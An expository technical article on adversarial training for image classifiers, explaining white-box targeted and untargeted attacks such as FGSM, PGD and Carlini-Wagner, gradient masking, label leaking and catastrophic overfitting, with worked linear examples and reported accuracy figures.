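# Adversarial training against white-box targeted attacks, compared with input transformation and input randomisation

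## White-box targeted attacks and the three kinds of defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns deliberately altered inputs. A neural network that labels ordinary photographs well will often mislabel one with high confidence after an attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues described such inputs in 2013, and researchers have since found them in speech recognition, translation and malware detection.

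Adversarial attacks are partly a security concern, since someone might craft spam that gets past a filter or a malicious program that a scanner passes as harmless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to study them even where no attacker exists, which is that random testing rarely finds rare failures. A system that fails once in a billion inputs will almost certainly pass a million random tests, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find the fault.

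Adversarial training trains the model on altered inputs, often mixed with ordinary ones. Input transformation leaves the model unchanged and first passes every input through a fixed operation, such as compression or denoising. Input randomisation also changes the input, but uses an operation drawn at random each time, such as a random resizing. Adversarial training has the highest reputation of the three, and Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) called it the best-performing method in practice in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. How far it deserves that reputation depends on who the attacker is and what counts as a successful attack.

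### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can falsify a claim of robustness without knowing which attacker it covers.

Take a model that assigns a class $C(x)$ to an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. A *clean sample* is an input as it comes from the data. An *adversarial sample* $x'$ is a version of it that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so as to make the model err. The attacker has succeeded when

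$$\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad C(x')\neq y,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of distance. Attackers can also try and fail. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore speak of a candidate adversarial image, which may or may not fool the model.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any one pixel, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may change all the pixels at once, each by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly use that budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 or 16/255 on ImageNet, whose larger photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Other measures include the $\ell_2$ norm, or Euclidean distance, which permits a large change to a few pixels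 if the rest stay the same, and the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the altered pixels.

Real attackers are not bound by these limits. A spammer, for example, has no reason to stop at eight steps per pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that the bounded attacker is a highly limited model, but defend it as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. Passing the test does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand a freer attacker.

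A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, by which a designer assumes that the enemy knows the mechanism. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for every input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker could recover it by subtraction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) likewise assumes that a white-box attacker knows the distribution from which a randomised defence draws, but not the draw itself.

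An attacker who knows the model's weights can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the model's output.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, so that $C(x')=t$. In some settings the target is obvious. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants it classified as harmless.

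Two percentages describe how a defence performs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of clean samples that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of samples it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and budget are reported with it, because it depends on how strong the attack was. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If a sample counts as lost when any attack breaks it, adding another attack can lower the figure but never raise it. Clean accuracy should be reported too, because a defence that makes the model less accurate on clean samples may do more harm than the attacks it stops.

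### Why targeted tests flatter a defence

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because the target differs from the correct class. The converse does not hold, since an attacker can make the model err without getting the error they wanted. Targeted attacks are therefore harder to achieve, and a defender who claims to resist them is making a weaker claim than one who claims to resist untargeted attacks, which might still succeed.

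Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the difference on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier. The paper's attack always succeeded, but the average Euclidean change it needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 for any error to 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely target. A single-step attack caused some error on 100% of the images, but it hit a random target on only 2% of them and the least likely target on none, even when it could use a change of any size.

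Defended models show the same gap. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a variant of adversarial training and tests a CIFAR-10 model against ten-step gradient attacks with different aims. Robust accuracy was 73.08% when the attack aimed at the least likely class, 70.24% when it aimed at a random class and 53.98% when any error counted. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the model's robustness by 19 points.

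There is still a good reason to report targeted results on ImageNet: many of its 1,000 classes are similar, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not a serious failure. Athalye and colleagues used random targets in their own ImageNet attacks for this reason, while noting that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a defence. Its method trains the model to produce similar outputs for a clean sample and its adversarial version, and all its ImageNet accuracies are measured under targeted attack. The claimed accuracy at a budget of 16/255 was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for earlier adversarial training.

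Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, objected that advice about testing attacks does not apply to defences. They also reran the targeted test on the released model with up to 1,000 gradient steps, where the original code took 20 by default. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen class 98.6% of the time. In the remaining 0.8% of cases, the model gave a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted. Under untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. The defence's developers replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released. If the released model is any guide, the choice of targeted tests was a smaller problem than stopping the attack too early, because a longer targeted attack broke the defence.

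The argument that untargeted tests are stricter assumes that the untargeted attacker searches well, which is not always true in practice. Untargeted attacks usually lower the correct class's score, whereas targeted ones raise another class's score, and Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a direct untargeted search. Kurakin and colleagues tested an undefended Inception v3 network at a budget of 16 pixel steps. It kept 25.9% accuracy under an untargeted iterative attack, but only 0.7% under the same kind of attack aimed at the least likely class.

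The multi-targeted attack by Qin and colleagues tries every wrong class as a target and succeeds if the model predicts any of them, so it is in effect a very thorough untargeted attack. The accuracy of one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models fell from 53.96% under the plain untargeted attack to 48.79% under the multi-targeted one. A defender who wants a believable figure should report untargeted robustness, and should count a sample as safe only after the attack has tried each target.

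### How the attacks work

The standard white-box attacks start from a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is low when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct class $y$ a high probability on input $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it.

The cheapest way to do so is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

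$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply it rises. FGSM keeps only the direction by taking the sign, then multiplies it by $\varepsilon$ so that every pixel changes by the full budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker can push all of them to the limit. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no attack within the budget could raise it more. Real networks are only roughly linear, but one step is still effective. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

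The targeted version changes two symbols:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

The target $t$ replaces the correct class, and the plus sign becomes a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss for class $t$. Kurakin and colleagues pick $t$ at random or use the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

A single large step trusts a gradient measured at the clean sample, and that gradient may mislead by the time the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures again after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs

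$$x^{0}=x+u,\qquad x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big),$$

where the attacker draws every entry of $u$ uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each round computes the gradient at the current point and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ then returns any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value to the edge of the permitted range. For a targeted attack one again puts $t$ for $y$ and a minus for the plus. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that everything here except the random start already existed under the name of the basic iterative method. They find the newer name somewhat confusing, since projected gradient descent is also a general technique of optimisation.

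Starting from a random point still improves the attack, because the loss surface right around a clean sample can be misleading, particularly when training has made it so. It also lets an attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of a handful of samples and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. On this view, PGD solves the inner maximisation of a min-max problem, and adversarial training is the outer minimisation.

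Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the number of PGD steps. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) combined adversarial training with a new network design and reached 55.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet under ten PGD steps, but 42.6% under 2,000. The attack's loss function also matters. Qin and colleagues got lower accuracies when they replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a difference between raw class scores.

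That replacement resembles the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the outcome, target class $t$, and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The $Z_i$ are the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. It stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making it succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. The attacker writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$ to keep it between 0 and 1, and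 optimises over $w$, which can take any value. The attack outputs a distance for each sample, and the fraction of samples whose distance exceeds a given budget is the robust accuracy at that budget.

Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It made the model so confident that the gradients of its probabilities rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoided this problem by using logits, and it found an adversarial sample for every image. Hiding useful gradients without removing the adversarial samples is called *gradient masking*.

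### A linear example

A linear model with 51 inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Its score is

$$s(x)=2x_0+0.2\,(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{50}),$$

and a positive score means the correct class. On the clean sample the one strong input $x_0$ equals 0.3 and each of the fifty weak inputs equals 0.03. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

| | Weight | Clean value | Clean contribution | Attacked value | Attacked contribution |
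|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fifty weak inputs (each) | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.3 in total | −0.07 | −0.7 in total |
| Score | | | **0.9** | | **−0.3** |

The gradient of the score is the list of weights. All of them are positive, so the attacker subtracts 0.1 from every input. This lowers the score by $0.1\times(2+50\times0.2)=1.2$, from 0.9 to −0.3, and the model predicts the other class. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. FGSM finds this attack in one step, and for a linear score it is the best available. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches the same point in four steps from the clean sample, or at most eight from a random start, and the projection keeps it there afterwards.

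The weak inputs account for a third of the clean score but five sixths of the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues used this mechanism to explain adversarial samples in general. The budget per input stays the same however many inputs there are, but its effects add up through the weights, so many individually negligible changes can produce a large change in output. They also showed this on a real task, where a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at a budget of 0.25.

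Random noise of the same size, with a coin toss deciding whether each input moves up or down by 0.1, would turn the score negative only about once in 19 million tries, because most of the changes would cancel out.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the size of the budget and how it is measured. The score reaches zero when the attacker changes each input by 0.075, so this sample would survive a per-input budget of 0.05 and count towards robust accuracy there, but would count against it at 0.1. An attacker limited by Euclidean distance would instead change the strong input most. The smallest change by that measure that brings the score to zero subtracts 0.3 from the strong input and 0.03 from each weak one, which in this example sets every input to zero.

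*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) mathematically analyses a similar but larger example. One input agrees with the correct class most of the time, say 95%, and a great many others each carry a weak signal with much more noise. A classifier that averages the weak inputs can exceed 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can shift each weak input by twice its average signal can make the group as a whole indicate the wrong class, which reduces the classifier's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

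### Three places to intervene

The undefended model $f_\theta(x)$ applies its weights $\theta$ directly to an altered input. A defender can either change the weights or add a step that processes the input first.

Adversarial training replaces the weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ fitted to adversarial samples, so the deployed system is $f_{\theta'}(x)$, with no extra parts. In the linear example, different numbers would replace 2 and 0.2. A white-box attacker can still compute gradients in the ordinary way, but the training is meant to keep attacks that follow them from succeeding.

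With input transformation, the deployed system is $f_\theta(g(x))$, where $g$ is a fixed operation that barely changes clean samples. The weights remain 2 and 0.2, so $g$ has to undo enough of the 0.1 shift before the weights multiply it. The attacker knows $g$ but has to alter $x$ before $g$ is applied. Many such operations involve rounding or other jumps and have no useful gradient, which stalls FGSM and PGD as written above. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces $g$ with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

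Input randomisation computes $f_\theta(t(x))$, where $t$ is now an operation, such as resizing, that the system draws at random from a distribution $T$ for each input. The attacker knows $T$ but not the draw, so a change that works for one resizing may fail for the next. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws.

Both input-side defences are practical because they need no retraining and can be placed in front of a model that somebody else built. But they leave the model as sensitive as it was. In the linear example, any uniform downward shift that gets past the first step still lowers the score by twelve times its size. Reducing that factor requires changing the weights.

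## How to train on clean and adversarial samples

Ordinary training computes the model's loss on a batch of clean samples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adversarial training also runs an attack on the current model before each update and includes the resulting adversarial samples in the loss with their correct labels.

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial samples, but their attack was too slow for wide use. FGSM made the idea practical because it needs only one gradient. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, each update goes as follows:

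1. Take a batch of clean samples $x$ with correct classes $y$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use FGSM to make one adversarial sample from each clean one, with the same label $y$.
3. Compute the loss on both versions and average the two.
4. Hold both versions fixed and update the weights to lower that average.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y)=\beta\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\beta)\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big),$$

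where $\beta$ is the share of the loss that comes from clean samples. Goodfellow and colleagues set it to 0.5 as a first guess and never tuned it. The attack has to run again at every update, because adversarial samples made at the start would exploit weights that the model no longer has.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this training cut a network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean samples also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial sample, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it could not show whether the network would withstand a better attack.

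### The linear example after training

The linear model in the previous section has a weight of 2 on one strong input and 0.2 on each of fifty weak inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.1 lowers the model's score from 0.9 to −0.3.

Suppose the model trains on this sample with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Each update changes every weight in proportion to the value of its input. On the clean sample the strong input is 0.3 and the weak ones are 0.03, so all the weights rise. On the attacked sample the strong input is 0.2 and the weak ones are −0.07, so the strong weight rises and the weak weights fall. Each unit of weight on a weak input adds 0.03 to the clean score, but the attack subtracts 0.1, for a net effect of −0.07.

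The weak weights stop falling at zero. If one went negative, the attacker would raise its input to 0.13 instead of lowering it, and training would push the weight back up. If the strong weight stays at 2, the result is:

| | Weight before | Weight after | Clean contribution after | Attacked contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fifty weak inputs (each) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
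| Score | | | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The attacked score is now positive, so the model classifies the attacked sample correctly. A uniform downward shift now lowers the score by twice the size of the shift, compared with twelve times before. The clean score also falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because the weak inputs carried some information about the class.

Training on equal shares of clean and adversarial samples gives the same result. The clean sample pulls each weak weight up in proportion to 0.03, and the adversarial sample pulls it down in proportion to 0.07. The logistic loss also gives a stronger pull to the version with the lower score, which is the adversarial one, so the downward pull is always larger.

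Random noise would not have this effect. If each weak input moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, its average value remains 0.03 and there is no reason for training to drop it. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST by training with two kinds of random noise as large as the attack. The networks still had FGSM error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence.

For any linear model the attack subtracts $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ from the score, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The adversarial loss on a sample of the positive class is therefore

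$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-s(x))\big).$$

This resembles standard $L^1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the logarithm, so unlike weight decay, it fades once the model classifies the attacked sample confidently. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, but with a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer, the network's training error stayed above 5%.

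### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to an Inception v3 network on ImageNet in 2016. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations by the average and spread of the current batch. They found it important for each batch to contain both clean and adversarial samples. In a batch of $m$ samples they replaced $k$ with adversarial versions and used the loss

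$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}}L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\Big).$$

With $m=32$, $k=16$ and $\lambda=0.3$, half of the samples were adversarial, but they had only $4.8/20.8$, or about 23%, of the total weight in the loss. In the linear example, if the strong weight stayed at 2, that share would leave the weak weights at about 0.08 each instead of zero.

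They also drew a new budget at random for each adversarial sample, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Each budget was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8, cut off at 16 pixel steps, so about 72% of the budgets were below 8. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe a similar fault in one-step training and call it epsilon overfitting. A CIFAR-10 model trained at a fixed 8/255 could have high accuracy under a one-step attack of size 6/255 and much lower accuracy at 2/255, although the smaller attack should be weaker.

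The training attack took one step towards the class that the model considered least likely. Kurakin and colleagues chose it after comparing several one-step attacks. Stepping towards a random class worked about equally well. Training with steps away from the model's top prediction gave almost no protection, with 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 16, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training.

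The main results at a budget of 16 were:

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network became nearly as accurate under the one-step targeted attack as on clean samples, but a white-box attacker who took more steps towards the same target still defeated it almost every time. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on samples from iterative attacks, but gained nothing and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later researchers trained robust ImageNet models on many-step attacks.

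### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, its accuracy was higher on adversarial samples (87.0% at a budget of 16) than on clean ones (76.6%).

They proposed *label leaking* as the explanation. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and one gradient step is a simple, predictable operation. A network that trains on many such perturbations can learn to recognise them and infer the correct class from them. They count a label as leaked if the model classifies the adversarial sample correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

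Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 examples at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors, so nobody had noticed the leak. Label leaking disappears if the attack does not use the correct label, which is a reason to aim one-step training attacks at a random or least likely class. It also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

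### How one-step training hides gradients

Removing the label does not remove the deeper problem with one-step training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a model can reach a low training loss in two very different ways. Write $x_1$ for the sample that the one-step attack produces. In the intended solution,

$$L(\theta,x_1,y)\approx\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx0,$$

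so no permitted perturbation does much harm. In the other solution,

$$L(\theta,x_1,y)\ll\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

which means that harmful perturbations exist but the one-step attack misses them. Training can produce this second solution because the weights determine both how the model classifies an adversarial sample and which adversarial sample the attack finds. Bending the loss surface sharply around each training sample is enough to send a single gradient step the wrong way. This is a form of gradient masking.

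Tramèr and colleagues found this bending in the network that Kurakin's group had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed in less useful directions.

The one-step attack becomes much stronger if it uses half the perturbation budget on a random step, to move the sample away from the distorted region, and the other half on a gradient step. This small change raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, though the attack still computes only one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps caused 58.3% error, so near the clean sample a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the network's own gradient. Adversarial samples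 made on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3% error, which is also more than the network's own one-step samples caused.

Their remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, generates some of the adversarial samples from other, already trained models. In each batch, the source is either the current model or one of these fixed models, chosen at random. Since the current model's weights do not affect a fixed model's gradients, training cannot weaken the attacks generated from it.

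Ensemble adversarial training helped against attackers who lack access to the model. For an Inception ResNet v2 network, the worst error under a set of attacks transferred from other models was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training. The network also won the first round of a 2017 defence competition with 70 entries. But white-box attackers who took a random step first, or several gradient steps, had about as much success as before. One of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks was weaker against the plain one-step white-box attack, with 43.3% error instead of 26.6%, because fewer of its training samples came from its own gradients. Ensemble adversarial training is therefore the wrong choice when the attacker knows the weights.

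### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues kept the current model as the source of the adversarial samples and used a stronger attack. They start from an explicit objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average. FGSM and PGD both estimate the inner maximum.

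The objective covers targeted attacks even though it doesn't include a target. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. If the worst-case loss on a sample is below $\log 2\approx0.69$, the correct class has more than half of the probability whatever the attacker does, so the model can't predict any other class. Their MNIST results fit this. A network trained on untargeted PGD samples had 92.7% accuracy under a 40-step targeted attack and 93.2% under the untargeted equivalent.

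On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 pixel steps, the choice of training attack made the following difference to their larger network:

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean samples | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM samples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD samples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network has the highest accuracy against FGSM (middle column) but no robustness to the stronger attack (last column). The PGD-trained network is much less accurate against FGSM, but it keeps most of that accuracy under the stronger attack.

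**Why the gradient is usable.** Updating the weights requires the gradient of the inner maximum, which looks difficult because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, removes the difficulty. If the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y),$$

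with $\delta^*$ held fixed on the right. A small change to the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, and also indirectly by moving $\delta^*$. But $\delta^*$ is already at a maximum, so moving it slightly within the budget makes no first-order difference, and the indirect effect drops out. The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, freeze it and compute an ordinary gradient.

Real training does not meet all of these conditions. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a poor solution to the inner maximisation can give a gradient of zero, which stops training before it reaches a minimum.

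*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts a further objection by Latorre and colleagues, that when several perturbations are equally bad, an update based on just one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had argued that any of the worst perturbations would give a direction that lowers the loss.

The linear example shows that the objection is right. After training, the weak weights are zero, so shifting the weak inputs has no effect on the score, and FGSM leaves them unchanged because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. The next update then raises the strong weight in proportion to 0.2 and each weak weight in proportion to 0.03. The first change adds $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ to the attacked score per unit of step size. But once the weak weights are positive, the attacker shifts those inputs to −0.07, which lowers the score by $50\times0.03\times0.07=0.105$,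 also per unit of step size. The attacked score therefore falls, even though the attack used in training had found an exact maximum.

In this case the damage is temporary, because the next attack does shift the weak inputs and the next update pushes their weights back down. The weights hover around zero, and they stay closer to it as the updates get smaller. Mądry and colleagues found no practical obstacle in their networks either, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

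Their MNIST network was small enough to inspect, and it had discarded inputs somewhat as the linear model does. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each multiplied the image by a constant and set everything below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. They then built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD attacks succeeded against it on every test image.

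### Choosing the training attack

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 pixel levels each, with a budget of 8. A pixel can move by up to 14, almost the whole permitted range of 16, so the attack can usually reach the edge of the budget from any random start. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. They ran the attack only once per sample, from a new random start, since the sample would get another start the next time it came up in training.

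An iterative attack can safely use the correct label, because label leaking disappears after several steps. A one-step attack should target a random class or the least likely class, or start from a random point.

Network size also matters. Small networks that learned well from clean samples sometimes predicted the same class for every input when trained on PGD samples. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean samples and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

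Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial samples. To do mixed training with PGD, one adds the clean loss to the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+L(\theta,x,y)\Big].$$

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* uses training on both clean and adversarial samples as its baseline on ImageNet. It reports that this performs better than the pure min-max objective, partly because it preserves accuracy on clean samples.

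### Fast training and sudden collapse

Each PGD step requires another gradient, so seven-step training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. This led researchers back to one-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM training can work after all if the attack starts from a random point. The attack draws a starting perturbation uniformly from the permitted range, takes one step of size $\alpha$ and clips the result to the budget.

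"Fast is better than free" measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. FGSM training without a random start gave 0.00%. Adding a random start gave 44.01%, and also increasing the step size to 10/255 gave 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for seven-step PGD training. But a step size of 16/255 reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%, even with the random start.

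Wong and colleagues call this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. Training appears to go well, and then robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. They suggested that the training samples were too uniform. Without a random start, FGSM changes practically every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, and a step of twice the budget has the same effect. That would also explain an earlier result by Tramèr and colleagues, who trained an MNIST network on their own random-step attack. The network had over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Their random step moves every pixel by a fixed amount, so it adds much less variety than a uniform draw.

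Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) disagree in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They modified PGD training to test whether variety mattered, and the modified version reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for the standard one. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a single gradient is more reliable over a short distance. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) supports this explanation by showing that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse.

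A random start only postpones the collapse. Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts fail at larger perturbation budgets. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, removed the random start and instead ran a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began. The model collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, which suggests that the ability to recover is what matters.

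Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack and PGD pushed the pixels in similar directions before the collapse but in unrelated directions afterwards, so the model was then in effect training on clean samples.

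The training loss barely reflected this collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so little steers it back to the robust weights.

Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out samples drops by more than eight points. The reset alone does not fix plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too, so Pan adds loss terms that keep the clean and adversarial outputs close. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with weight averaging. Because there were only four runs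 with the reset, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%.

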